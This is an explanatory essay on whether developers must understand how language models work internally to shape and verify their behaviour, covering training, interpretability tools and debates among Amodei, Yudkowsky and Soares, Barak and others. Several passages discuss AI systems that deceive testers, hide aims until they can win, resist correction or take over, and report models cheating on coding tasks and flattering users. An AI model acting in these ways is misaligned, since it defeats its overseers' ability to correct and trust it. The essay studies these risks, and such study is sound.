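# Whether Understanding How AI Systems Work Is Necessary for Shaping Their Behaviour

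## What it means to understand an AI system and to shape it

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models by adjusting a vast set of numbers until the answers are acceptable, rather than by writing rules for how to answer. They can describe the training, but they mostly cannot explain how the trained model produces its answers. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that nobody should rely on such a system until someone has worked out what happens inside it. Others reply that people educate children, build machines and run large organisations without that kind of knowledge.

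Shaping an AI system means changing how it tends to behave, through training, instruction or incentives. This raises three separate questions: whether anyone can make such a change, whether it will hold in new situations, and whether anyone can tell that it has held. The word "understanding" is at least as ambiguous, and knowing how developers make a language model helps clarify what it might cover.

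### How training works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns numbers standing for words into other numbers. The weights, or parameters, set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next, and they stay fixed while people use the model. The activations are the numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Large models have billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. So they start with random values and have the network predict the next word in a large body of text, trillions of times. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

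The usual rule for nudging the weights is gradient descent. Suppose a model is y = wx, with the weight w at 1, an input x of 2 and a target of 6. The model outputs 2. The loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, is ½(wx − 6)² = 8. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is (wx − 6)·x, here (2 − 6)·2 = −8. Because the slope is negative, raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes to 1 − 0.1·(−8) = 1.8, and the output becomes 3.6. At the next step the slope is (3.6 − 6)·2 = −4.8, so the weight moves to 2.28 and the output to 4.56. Each step leaves 60% of the previous error (4, then 2.4, then 1.44), and the weight approaches 3, where the output is exactly 6. A step size above 0.5 would make the error grow instead.

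This calculation did not depend on what w is for. Gradient descent uses only the slope for each weight, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. Suppose a second weight v multiplies the result of the first, so that y = vwx. The slope for w is then (vwx − 6)·v·x, which is how much the loss responds to the output times how much the output responds to w. A deep network has longer products of the same kind, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight in a single pass, working backwards from the output. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next (2.3 if the probability was 10%, 0.69 if it was 50%). The procedure is otherwise the same, so a developer can improve a trillion weights without knowing what any one of them does.

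However, the rule does not fully determine how the model behaves on inputs outside the training data. Suppose the toy model gains a constant, y = wx + b, and keeps its single training example. Any pair of values with 2w + b = 6 now fits that example perfectly. Gradient descent from w = 1 and b = 0 settles at w = 2.6 and b = 0.8, while from w = 0 and b = 0 it settles at w = 2.4 and b = 1.2. Both models output 6 when x is 2, so testing them there cannot tell them apart, but when x is 10, one outputs 26.8 and the other 25.2. How trained behaviour carries over to new inputs is called generalisation, and a network with billions of weights has many more ways to fit the training data while differing elsewhere.

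A model trained only to predict text continues documents and does not yet act as an assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its *Training Data Summary* (2026) that the text used for Claude Opus 5 came to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That total includes the prompts and preference data from a further stage, reinforcement learning. Commonly, people or another AI model compare several answers to one prompt and mark the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then use gradient descent again to make the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores.

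Written principles can enter the process too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) mentions that it is also used to rank responses. The principles are in plain English, and nobody translates them directly into weight settings. Like everything else in training, they change the weights through gradient descent, by affecting which texts the model trains on and which answers count as good.

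### What is missing when nobody understands a model

Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the work resembles gardening, because someone can water and weed a tomato plant without learning how the plant works. Developers do have more complete access to a network than even a botanist has to a tomato plant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight of a network, can compute its output for any input and can repeat any experiment exactly. Even with this access, they do not understand the network.

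A scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 helps to locate the gap. He held that anything that processes information can be analysed at three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical system carries them out. For a cash register, the computational level is addition, which is why the order of the shopping does not affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, one register may add in decimal and another in binary, and either method can be implemented with gears or transistors.

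For a language model, the implementation level is matrix multiplication on chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people know essentially all there is to know about it in formal terms. The top level is also fairly well understood, since people wrote down the training objective. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can be learned from that level alone. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had reasoned, without looking inside the model, that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness ought to be irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, a number that people write less often. On a simple cipher, it decoded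 51% of messages that were likely sentences and 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. But they could predict only the direction of the effect, not its size, and the objective that developers set is only a guide to what a network ends up doing. The middle level, that of the algorithm, remains poorly understood.

### Prediction, intervention, mechanism

Marr's levels are one way to classify knowledge about a system. Another, independent of his levels, is by what a person can do with the knowledge.

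Predictive knowledge is the ability to say what a system will do without knowing why. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2018), M. Chirimuuta discusses Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's argument that an oracle that forecast every observation correctly would still not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how the forecasts arose. She finds that in neuroscience, the models that predict neurons best have become harder to understand than their cruder predecessors. Language models allow a limited version of the oracle. Anyone with the weights can predict a model's answer to a prompt perfectly by running a copy of the model, but this doesn't help with prompts that nobody has thought to run.

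A barometer predicts storms, but nobody can prevent a storm by interfering with a barometer. The philosopher James Woodward uses this example in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) to separate prediction from a stronger kind of knowledge. If an experimenter picked readings with a random number generator and fixed the dial at each one, the link between reading and storm would disappear, since air pressure had been causing both. The stronger kind, interventional knowledge, is knowledge of the links that remain when someone sets one variable independently in this way. An intervention in Woodward's sense changes one thing so that any effect on the outcome comes only through that thing. A drug trial in which the patients find out that they are getting the drug fails this condition, because hope may help them recover. So does an experiment in which a developer changes the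 training data and the model's instructions at once and attributes the result to the data.

Woodward's larger claim is that to explain an outcome is to cite a relationship that one could in principle use to control it, and so to answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. A review of his 2003 book, *Making Things Happen*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares his account with two rivals, using the example of a patient who recovers after taking a drug. For Carl Hempel, the explanation cites a law that the drug raises the chance of recovery. For Wesley Salmon, it must describe the chemical processes in the patient's body. For Woodward, it is enough that the patient would probably not have recovered without the drug. On his account, a developer who knows how a model's behaviour responds to changes in training already understands something, even if the model's internal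 workings remain unknown. The reviewer objects that Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions, which are themselves causes, and thinks this circularity is harmless only if the theory is about how to test causal claims and not about what they mean. Developers need the theory for testing, so the objection matters little to whether they must understand how a model works to shape its behaviour.

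How much this sort of understanding is worth depends on its range. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, imagine a formula for the height of a plant:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + unknown influences

If the formula correctly gives the extra growth from extra water, it explains that growth, but only shallowly, because it fails when a gardener pours on the whole season's supply on the last day. A theory of the plant's physiology would presumably still hold in that case, which is what makes an explanation deep according to Hitchcock and Woodward. They add that deeper is not always better, because in biology and the social sciences, rough generalisations from data are often more accurate within their own domain than deep theories are. A developer's rule of thumb, such as that more examples of polite refusals in training make a model refuse more politely,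 is like the plant formula. It may be quite accurate, but it doesn't tell the developer when it will stop holding.

Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of which internal parts and processes produce a behaviour, and how. A trial can show that a drug works without revealing its mechanism of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes. Matching a network's behaviour perfectly is not enough either, because many different algorithms can compute the same outputs from the same inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that the intermediate steps of an explanation should also match the network's activations layer by layer. Mechanistic understanding is useful in practice, according to Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, because knowing which parts are responsible for a behaviour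 shows where one might change it.

It is less clear how much understanding is enough. The philosopher Carl Craver calls even the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse a mere sketch of a mechanism, because it gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but left out the molecules that open and close them. His critics answer that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Williams and colleagues doubt that a neural network has a single correct division into parts, and would judge a division by whether it serves the purpose at hand, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. If they are right, anyone who claims that "we must understand the model first" also needs to say in how much detail and for what purpose.

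### Tools for looking inside

Interpretability research seeks to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and its most basic method is to intervene, in Woodward's sense, on parts of the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example in which an input X produces activations H₁, these produce activations H₂, and H₂ produces the output Y. A researcher can set one neuron in H₂ to zero, or replace its value with the one it had on a different input (called patching), and then recompute Y. If the output changes, the neuron mattered for that input. The neuron may have mattered even if the output stays the same, because other components sometimes take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, according to Quanta Magazine.

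A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Sparse autoencoders address a different problem. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have neurons, by spreading each feature over many neurons as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation pattern as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary of such directions. People then try to label an item by looking at the texts that strongly activate it. The result depends on the experimenter's settings, and Williams and colleagues describe how one feature can split into several finer ones, with no principled way to choose between the divisions.

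A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its behaviour one way. They can get one for politeness by averaging the activations on polite prompts and subtracting the average on rude ones. Steering happens inside the network, but it is more like running a drug trial than studying the drug's biochemistry, because a researcher may know that the added direction makes answers politer without knowing what the later layers do with it.

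### Three claims about necessity

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of a locked front door, which one must use the key to open without violence. A single case of the door opening peacefully without the key would refute this claim. If the key turned but the door stayed shut, that would show only that using the key is not sufficient. The claim covers only non-violent methods, so a burglar who forces the door is not a counterexample.

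"Understanding is necessary for shaping AI systems" can mean any of these:

1. Without understanding a system, nobody can shape its behaviour at all.
2. Without understanding it, nobody can shape its behaviour reliably, so that the change holds in new situations.
3. Without understanding it, nobody can verify that the shaping worked, including in situations that nobody tested.

If understanding means mechanistic understanding, ordinary training refutes the first claim. Developers turn random weights into assistants that answer questions and decline some requests without knowing the algorithms inside them. The claim can hold only if understanding includes interventional knowledge, which is knowing how different changes affect behaviour. It is then close to trivial, because a developer without that knowledge could succeed only by luck.

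The second claim is harder to refute. The counterexample must be a system that people shaped without mechanistic understanding and that kept behaving as intended in situations unlike its training. The range of situations and the tolerable failure rate must be set beforehand, and passing the developer's own tests would not be enough. Failures are weaker evidence for the claim than they may seem, because a model that nobody understood and that misbehaved might have needed better training data rather than better understanding. The claim may also mean either that no possible method could work without understanding or only that no current method can. A lack of counterexamples today supports the claim about current methods much better than the claim about all possible methods.

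A counterexample to the third claim is a case in which someone used only inputs and outputs to reach a justified conclusion about untested situations. The method must have given good grounds for the conclusion, so a correct guess is not enough.

The second claim can be false while the third is true, because a system may be reliable without anyone being able to know that it is. This makes the second claim hard to test. If verification requires understanding, nobody could identify a reliable system they did not understand until it had built up a long record in use. Waiting for that record may be tolerable where failures are frequent and do little harm, but where a single failure could do great harm, it means running the risk that verification was supposed to rule out.

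## The view that reliable shaping requires understanding

People who hold that developers must understand AI systems before relying on them are usually thinking of failures too harmful to learn from by trial and error. For instance, an AI might deceive the people in charge of it or help someone build a weapon. They mostly accept that training can turn a network into a useful assistant, but they worry about how that assistant will act in untested situations and how anyone could find out beforehand.

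Few people in this debate claim that researchers already understand the models. One exception was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of understanding them. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, answered that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm later admitted the claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* recounts the episode on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They are two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, and their argument for understanding differs from the one people inside AI companies tend to give.

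### Ruling out behaviour that nobody has seen

The best-known case for this view from inside the industry is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but a language model's features emerge during training without anyone writing them. Amodei argues that developers who don't know the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour "cannot meaningfully predict" the harmful things it might do against their intentions, and so struggle to rule them out.

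Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, are an example. The number of possible jailbreaks is huge, and the only way to discover one is to try it, so a developer who has tried a million prompts without success still has to guess about the rest. Amodei thinks that someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He makes a similar point about finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes can do great harm and companies hold back from using AI partly because they cannot set limits on its errors.

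Testing a model for deception is also difficult because a deceptive model would be expected to falsify its answers. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists: one can learn something from how they answer, but it would be foolish to rely on it. He would like interpretability to work like a test set in machine learning, which is a set of examples that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general or has only adapted to the examples it saw. Training that rewards good behaviour may produce a model that only appears to have good aims, and examining its internals would be an independent check, as long as developers don't train on it. Amodei therefore warns against rewarding a model for how its internals look, and even against using the results too often to decide how to adjust the training, since each use makes the check a little less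 independent.

In this scheme, ordinary training still shapes the model. Amodei compares inspecting and training a model to a doctor scanning a patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to see whether it is working. His argument therefore supports the claim that developers need understanding to verify a model's behaviour. It only indirectly supports the claim that reliable shaping requires understanding, because a developer who finds a fault can try to correct it. It does not support the claim that shaping is impossible without understanding.

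Amodei says that dealing with the most serious risks will require seeing inside models much more clearly than anyone could in 2025, and that it would be "basically unacceptable" to remain totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He doesn't say how much understanding would be enough. He writes that progress in interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it somewhat easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems, and he adds in a footnote that interpretability isn't the only tool for reducing risk. Nanda first read him as saying that it is the only reliable way to detect deception, then corrected himself. Amodei also lists economies and the development of the human brain among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. He thought reliable diagnosis was likely within five to ten years, but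 also that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) call internal transparency "a basic requirement for building aligned systems". They want developers to design for it from the start rather than rely only on better tools for examining finished models. They would build a network from modules that people can inspect separately, limit how many unrelated features each unit represents, and record where each internal representation came from. They would also add audit hooks, which keep a permanent log of the model's internal states, so that an outside auditor could trace a decision to the part of the network that produced it. A regulator might then confirm that a model's decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. The researchers accept that these constraints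 would reduce raw capacity somewhat.

They also write that training on human feedback can shape outputs at scale, while interpretability can be used to verify that the process behind those outputs is sound. They put more weight than Amodei does on who does the checking, since auditors, insurers and buyers need evidence they can reproduce without trusting the developer. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt that such evidence would be reliable. The tools don't yet scale to the largest models, several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and a persuasive account of a model's reasoning may be wrong. People can manipulate SHAP, a popular method for explaining a model's decisions, so that it attributes them to harmless features when the model is using sensitive ones such as race. An auditor using such tools might certify a bad model more confidently than one who had only tested it. The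 paper proposes prototypes and pilot audits but doesn't report any, so it is better at explaining why a transparent model would be useful than at showing that developers can build one that is also highly capable.

### How much understanding is missing

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. Their example of a crafted system is Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have said exactly what each number in the program meant, and predicted with some confidence how changing it would affect the program's behaviour. They had no reason to include a number whose purpose they didn't know. If Anyone Builds It puts all the achievements of interpretability at less than a thousandth of that level of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that the field would have to get 50 to 5,000 times further before it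 could deal with AI's biggest problems. They admit that they did not calculate the one-thousandth figure. There is no unit for measuring understanding, and the two ends of their other estimate differ by a factor of a hundred, so these numbers mainly show how pessimistic they are.

A favourite success among people who hold this view helps explain their pessimism about shaping models without understanding them. Language models once tended to insist that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the small model which number was bigger, some of the most active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 in a calendar or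 a Bible. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration because he had never seen anyone find an influence inside a model's reasoning and remove it to fix a mistake. But he noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. The researchers knew roughly what millions of positions were related to, without knowing everything about any one of them. Their intervention shows that the dates and verses were interfering with the comparison, but it doesn't explain how the model compares two numbers when nothing interferes.

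In Marr's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers lack an understanding of AI systems at the algorithmic level, which more knowledge of the hardware or the training rule wouldn't provide. Similarly, someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner needs an explanation of the gears, and one about quantum fields would be useless even though the gears obey quantum physics. Yudkowsky and Soares say understanding would help alignment enormously but wouldn't fully solve it, because reading an AI's mind "doesn't automatically let you arrange it to your liking".

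*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need to understand better how training data shapes a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. The argument starts from the claim that nearly all current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from, including human feedback. A developer with a complete map of the circuits in a finished model would still not know which change to the data would have produced different circuits. The paper proposes that researchers learn both to "read" networks through interpretability and to "write" them by choosing data whose effects they can foresee.

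The simplest part of their argument is that two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards, as the two toy models in the previous section did. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, to argue that this problem may remain even with better training data that only the intended behaviour fits perfectly.

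Suppose that training could lead to a simple solution U or a complex solution V. V is what the developers want and fits the data slightly better. In Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, the more probable solution after n examples is approximately the one with the lower score:

score = loss × n + complexity × log n

Because n grows faster than log n, the solution that fits better eventually becomes more probable, but the simpler one can be more probable until then. In a made-up example where V's average loss is 0.01 lower than U's and its complexity is 50 higher, U is more probable while 0.01n is less than 50 log n, which is up to about 54,500 examples using natural logarithms. A developer who stopped at 40,000 would probably get a simplified version of the intended behaviour, even though the intended behaviour fit the data better.

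Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive. Some evidence suggests that the two can behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learning a regression task approached a simpler solution first and then moved to a more complex one. In that case, however, the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or hurt, depending on the task. The formula also implies that enough data would overcome the preference, so it doesn't show that understanding is the only remedy. But it does show that a developer who doesn't know how complex the competing solutions are can't say how much data would be enough.

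This is the most direct argument that reliable shaping requires understanding, though it applies to aligning an AI by shaping its training data and might not apply to other methods. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also support the claim about verification, since they hold that standard tests cannot give assurance about new situations. They don't support the claim that shaping is impossible without understanding, and they call existing methods surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. The understanding they ask for is largely interventional, because it concerns what would happen if the data were different, but they want it to be deep enough to hold outside the conditions developers have tried. They concede that this much understanding may not be achievable.

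### Only one try

None of this shows that trial and error could not do the job instead. Yudkowsky and Soares in fact think that it could, given enough attempts, according to Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compares this to the early aviators, some of whom died before anyone designed a plane that pilots could control. The trouble is that a failed attempt to control a superintelligence, an AI better than every human at almost every mental task, might kill everyone and leave nobody to try again. The argument can be set out like this:

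1. With methods like today's, developers may build an AI that is able to kill everyone and to resist correction.
2. If that AI tried to kill everyone, it would succeed, and nobody would get a second attempt.
3. Developers can therefore test their methods only on weaker AIs.
4. Success with weaker AIs is not a reliable guide to the more powerful one, unless developers understand their methods and the AI well enough to know why the success should carry over.
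5. Developers do not have that understanding.
6. So they cannot rely on their methods the first time it matters.

Only premise 4 concerns understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to support the idea that training has unpredictable results. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, which might explain a taste for fat and sugar, but hardly anyone would have predicted from this that people would prefer ice cream frozen rather than melted. They expect a trained AI's goals to differ from its developers' intentions in similarly odd ways, and the difference might not matter until the AI was powerful enough to act on those goals.

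If the argument works, it supports the claim that without understanding, nobody can reliably shape a superintelligence or verify in advance that the shaping has worked. It applies much less to today's chatbots, whose developers get many tries.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the argument depends on a sharp line between AIs too weak to do harm and AIs too strong to stop. They think power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can observe problems and correct them. If scientists engineered each generation of humans to be smarter than the last, the descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but people could learn from the many generations in between.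 They also point to OpenAI's models, which became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them, without finding a general solution to alignment.

They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change a mind only through the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network. They therefore expect a much closer link between training and behaviour, more like the one between a child's upbringing and their moral views as an adult.

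Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the continuum and still deny that it gives people enough time. Yudkowsky (2026) gives an example from the Second World War in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along most of its borders, and expected the Ardennes forest to slow any army that tried to go around the forts. In May 1940 Germany attacked through the forest. The German battalions arrived gradually, one after another, but France could not learn from the first few and rebuild its defences before the others came.

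A system for correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to fix a battery problem, and the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could then no longer receive another update to undo the mistake. Adler applies the same reasoning to any plan to detect a misaligned superintelligence early and switch it off, because that plan would itself have to work the first time. He is a little torn, because he feels it should be possible to add some safety this way, but he wouldn't want to rely on it when the stakes are so high.

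A long middle stage helps little if nobody notices what is wrong. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage. The generator works, and the owner shares the plans without ever thinking to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. Hidden aims would be even harder to notice, because an AI that behaved well only until it could win would look just like one that its developers had successfully corrected.

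Barnett and colleagues think that this kind of reasoning makes the theory impossible to test. They write that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. This is a fair complaint against anyone who treats good behaviour as no evidence. But people trust the coworker partly because they have known many others who could have poisoned them and didn't, and nobody has a comparable record for AIs that could kill everyone and get away with it.

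Yudkowsky's examples are weak evidence because he chose projects that failed. A commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Having a single attempt makes failure more serious, but it doesn't show how likely failure is.

The dispute therefore rests mainly on premise 4. Even if AI power grows smoothly, there will be a first AI that could win, unless progress stops before then. Smooth growth affects how closely earlier AIs resemble that one, and so how much developers can learn from them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the same discussion, expects people to learn a lot from experiments, and Sam Marks suggests that AIs may begin to deceive before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that nobody doubts they will learn something, and that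 the question is whether they will learn enough. Another commenter thought this made the disagreement one of quantity, which the post's arguments could not settle. That seems right, because the stories of Mars landers and French forts show that lessons sometimes fail to carry over, but estimating how much carries over from one AI to a stronger one requires evidence about AIs.

It is also unclear how much understanding would satisfy premise 4. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser had leaked into the feed lines during the eleven-month flight. Its engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience of earlier probes. Yudkowsky says this knowledge brought the mission so close to success, but it wasn't enough. By that standard, interpretability would have to go well beyond what Amodei asks for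 before developers could trust a superintelligence on the first attempt. One commenter expressed a more modest hope that looking inside a model would reveal a dangerous failure while people could still act, so that developers would get another try.

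## The view that behaviour can be shaped without understanding

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, holds that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". He made the claim in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 essay on the blog Windows on Theory. He defines alignment as an AI's compliance with a written specification. The AI should follow the text exactly where the text is clear, and elsewhere do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable.

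### Holding a system to a specification

Barak points out that people already align corporations and software without fully understanding them, by requiring them to meet technical specifications, regulations and contracts. American laws and regulations run to hundreds of thousands of pages, and courts settle contradictions between them. Large programs need a detailed specification for each component so that other components can rely on it.

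Software is a doubtful example, because its programmers can usually explain it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that if the core of the Linux operating system reliably does something odd, the people who work on it can often find out why in minutes, whereas explaining why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades. Corporations are a better example, since no regulator knows everything that goes on inside a bank. But a bank consists of people who can read the rules and report their colleagues, and the same methods may work less well on an AI system, which isn't made up of people.

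Barak wants AIs in high-stakes uses to comply as reliably as the use demands. Commercial aviation, for example, has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. He says that developers don't yet know how to get such reliability from an AI, or how to make it comply when an adversary writes part of its input. The example of corporations shows that people can shape a complex system they only partly understand, and that the results can last, but the claim that this will also work for AI is still a prediction.

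Barak also doubts that understanding could provide the necessary reliability. He suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently messy. If so, an explanation simple enough to follow would leave out many exceptions, while one that described the system correctly in 99.999% of cases would include too many for anyone to follow. Even 99.999% would mean about 160 errors in 16 million flights. For safety, Barak would choose the reliable description over the intelligible one. He gives no measurements to show that this trade-off exists. If it does, it is a good reason to think interpretability is not sufficient, but interpretability could still be necessary, because the other methods might not be reliable enough either.

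An inaccurate tool can still be useful for comparisons, just as a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high can show which of two rooms is warmer. Barak thinks interpretability could help show researchers which of two training methods leads to more deception. He also expects it to lead to other safety methods, serve as a sanity check and increase public trust. Reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, may be much more robust than reading its activations. He adds that he may be wrong and that interpretability may prove necessary. Comparing training methods for deception is a kind of verification, so he is closer to Amodei than his slogan suggests, though he doesn't think safety depends on interpretability.

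Barak relies mainly on detection to catch what training misses. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that alarms, not locks, keep burglars away. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. If a monitor independently caught 5% of such queries, a person who needed fifty of them would have a 92% chance of being caught. The monitor could work using only the model's inputs and outputs. It might also reveal new faults before they did widespread damage, but only once the model was in use, which is too late for failures that must not happen even once.

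### Gradient descent and evolution

A model is more likely to follow its specification in new situations if training closely determines what the model becomes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to determine this only loosely, as natural selection did with human tastes. Barnett and colleagues reject that comparison because evolution could act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns, while gradient descent acts on every weight.

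Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. The toy model y = wx shows why this matters. Suppose a creature's survival requires an output of 6 when x is 2, but evolution can set only the starting weight and the step size. The creature then learns from its surroundings, which pair an input of 2 with a target of 10. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes to 5 and the output to 10, whatever the starting weight was. A developer who also chooses the target can set it to 6 and get that output. Evolution's surprising results are therefore little evidence of how well someone could predict a network's behaviour from its objective and data. The comparison they prefer, with upbringing, is more encouraging, because a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will almost certainly agree.

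Quintin Pope, one of the two optimists Byrnes was answering, raises a related objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness for its own sake because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model's training data contains countless examples of people acquiring values and acting on them. In September 2023, Pope won a $50,000 prize from the foundation Open Philanthropy for an essay against the idea that AIs will suddenly become more capable and abandon human values, as Oregon State University reports in *The conscience of AI*.

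One commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that being able to change every weight does not give developers fine control. Developers change the weights through a simple measure of error and a simple update rule, which would both easily fit into DNA. The commenter said that in practice they choose the measure "on vibes and see what works". This is a fair point about the measure, but it leaves out the data. At four bytes each, Anthropic's 10 trillion tokens would take up about 40 terabytes, roughly 50,000 times the size of the human genome. Developers can therefore put far more information into a model than evolution could put into a person. However, they cannot read most of the data, so they don't know it in the way the argument for prediction requires.

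Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent gives finer control than natural selection, but they think this makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes, which is too little to hold a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to make them seem friendly. A model trained by gradient descent has room for vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it can learn to produce friendly conversation without friendship, just as it can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk. They concede that gradient descent also favours simpler solutions, though less strongly. The extra capacity lets training match the intended behaviour more exactly, but it also leaves more possible reasons for that behaviour.

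The contrast with evolution therefore strongly supports the claim that developers can shape behaviour. It also removes one reason to expect strange results in new situations, but it doesn't show that the results will be good. Barnett and colleagues also have some direct evidence, since millions of people use AIs every day in situations that were not in the training data, and most of the time nothing terrible happens. Yudkowsky and Soares list exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and ChatGPT becoming extremely flattering after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that these faults are rare, and human rather than alien. That is a good answer to the theory that AIs have alien drives, but a model that learns to flatter when its developers wanted it to help has still not learned what they intended.

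### Access and repetition

In 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose published "AI Is Easy to Control", in which they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. In their main comparison, which Byrnes quotes, they argue that someone who could observe and modify everything in a human brain could calculate exactly which changes to its connections would produce a desired change in behaviour. Parents can't do this, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. Developers can make this calculation for an AI. They can also decide everything it sees, try an intervention in many simulated environments and reset its memory each time so that it can't adapt to the experiment.

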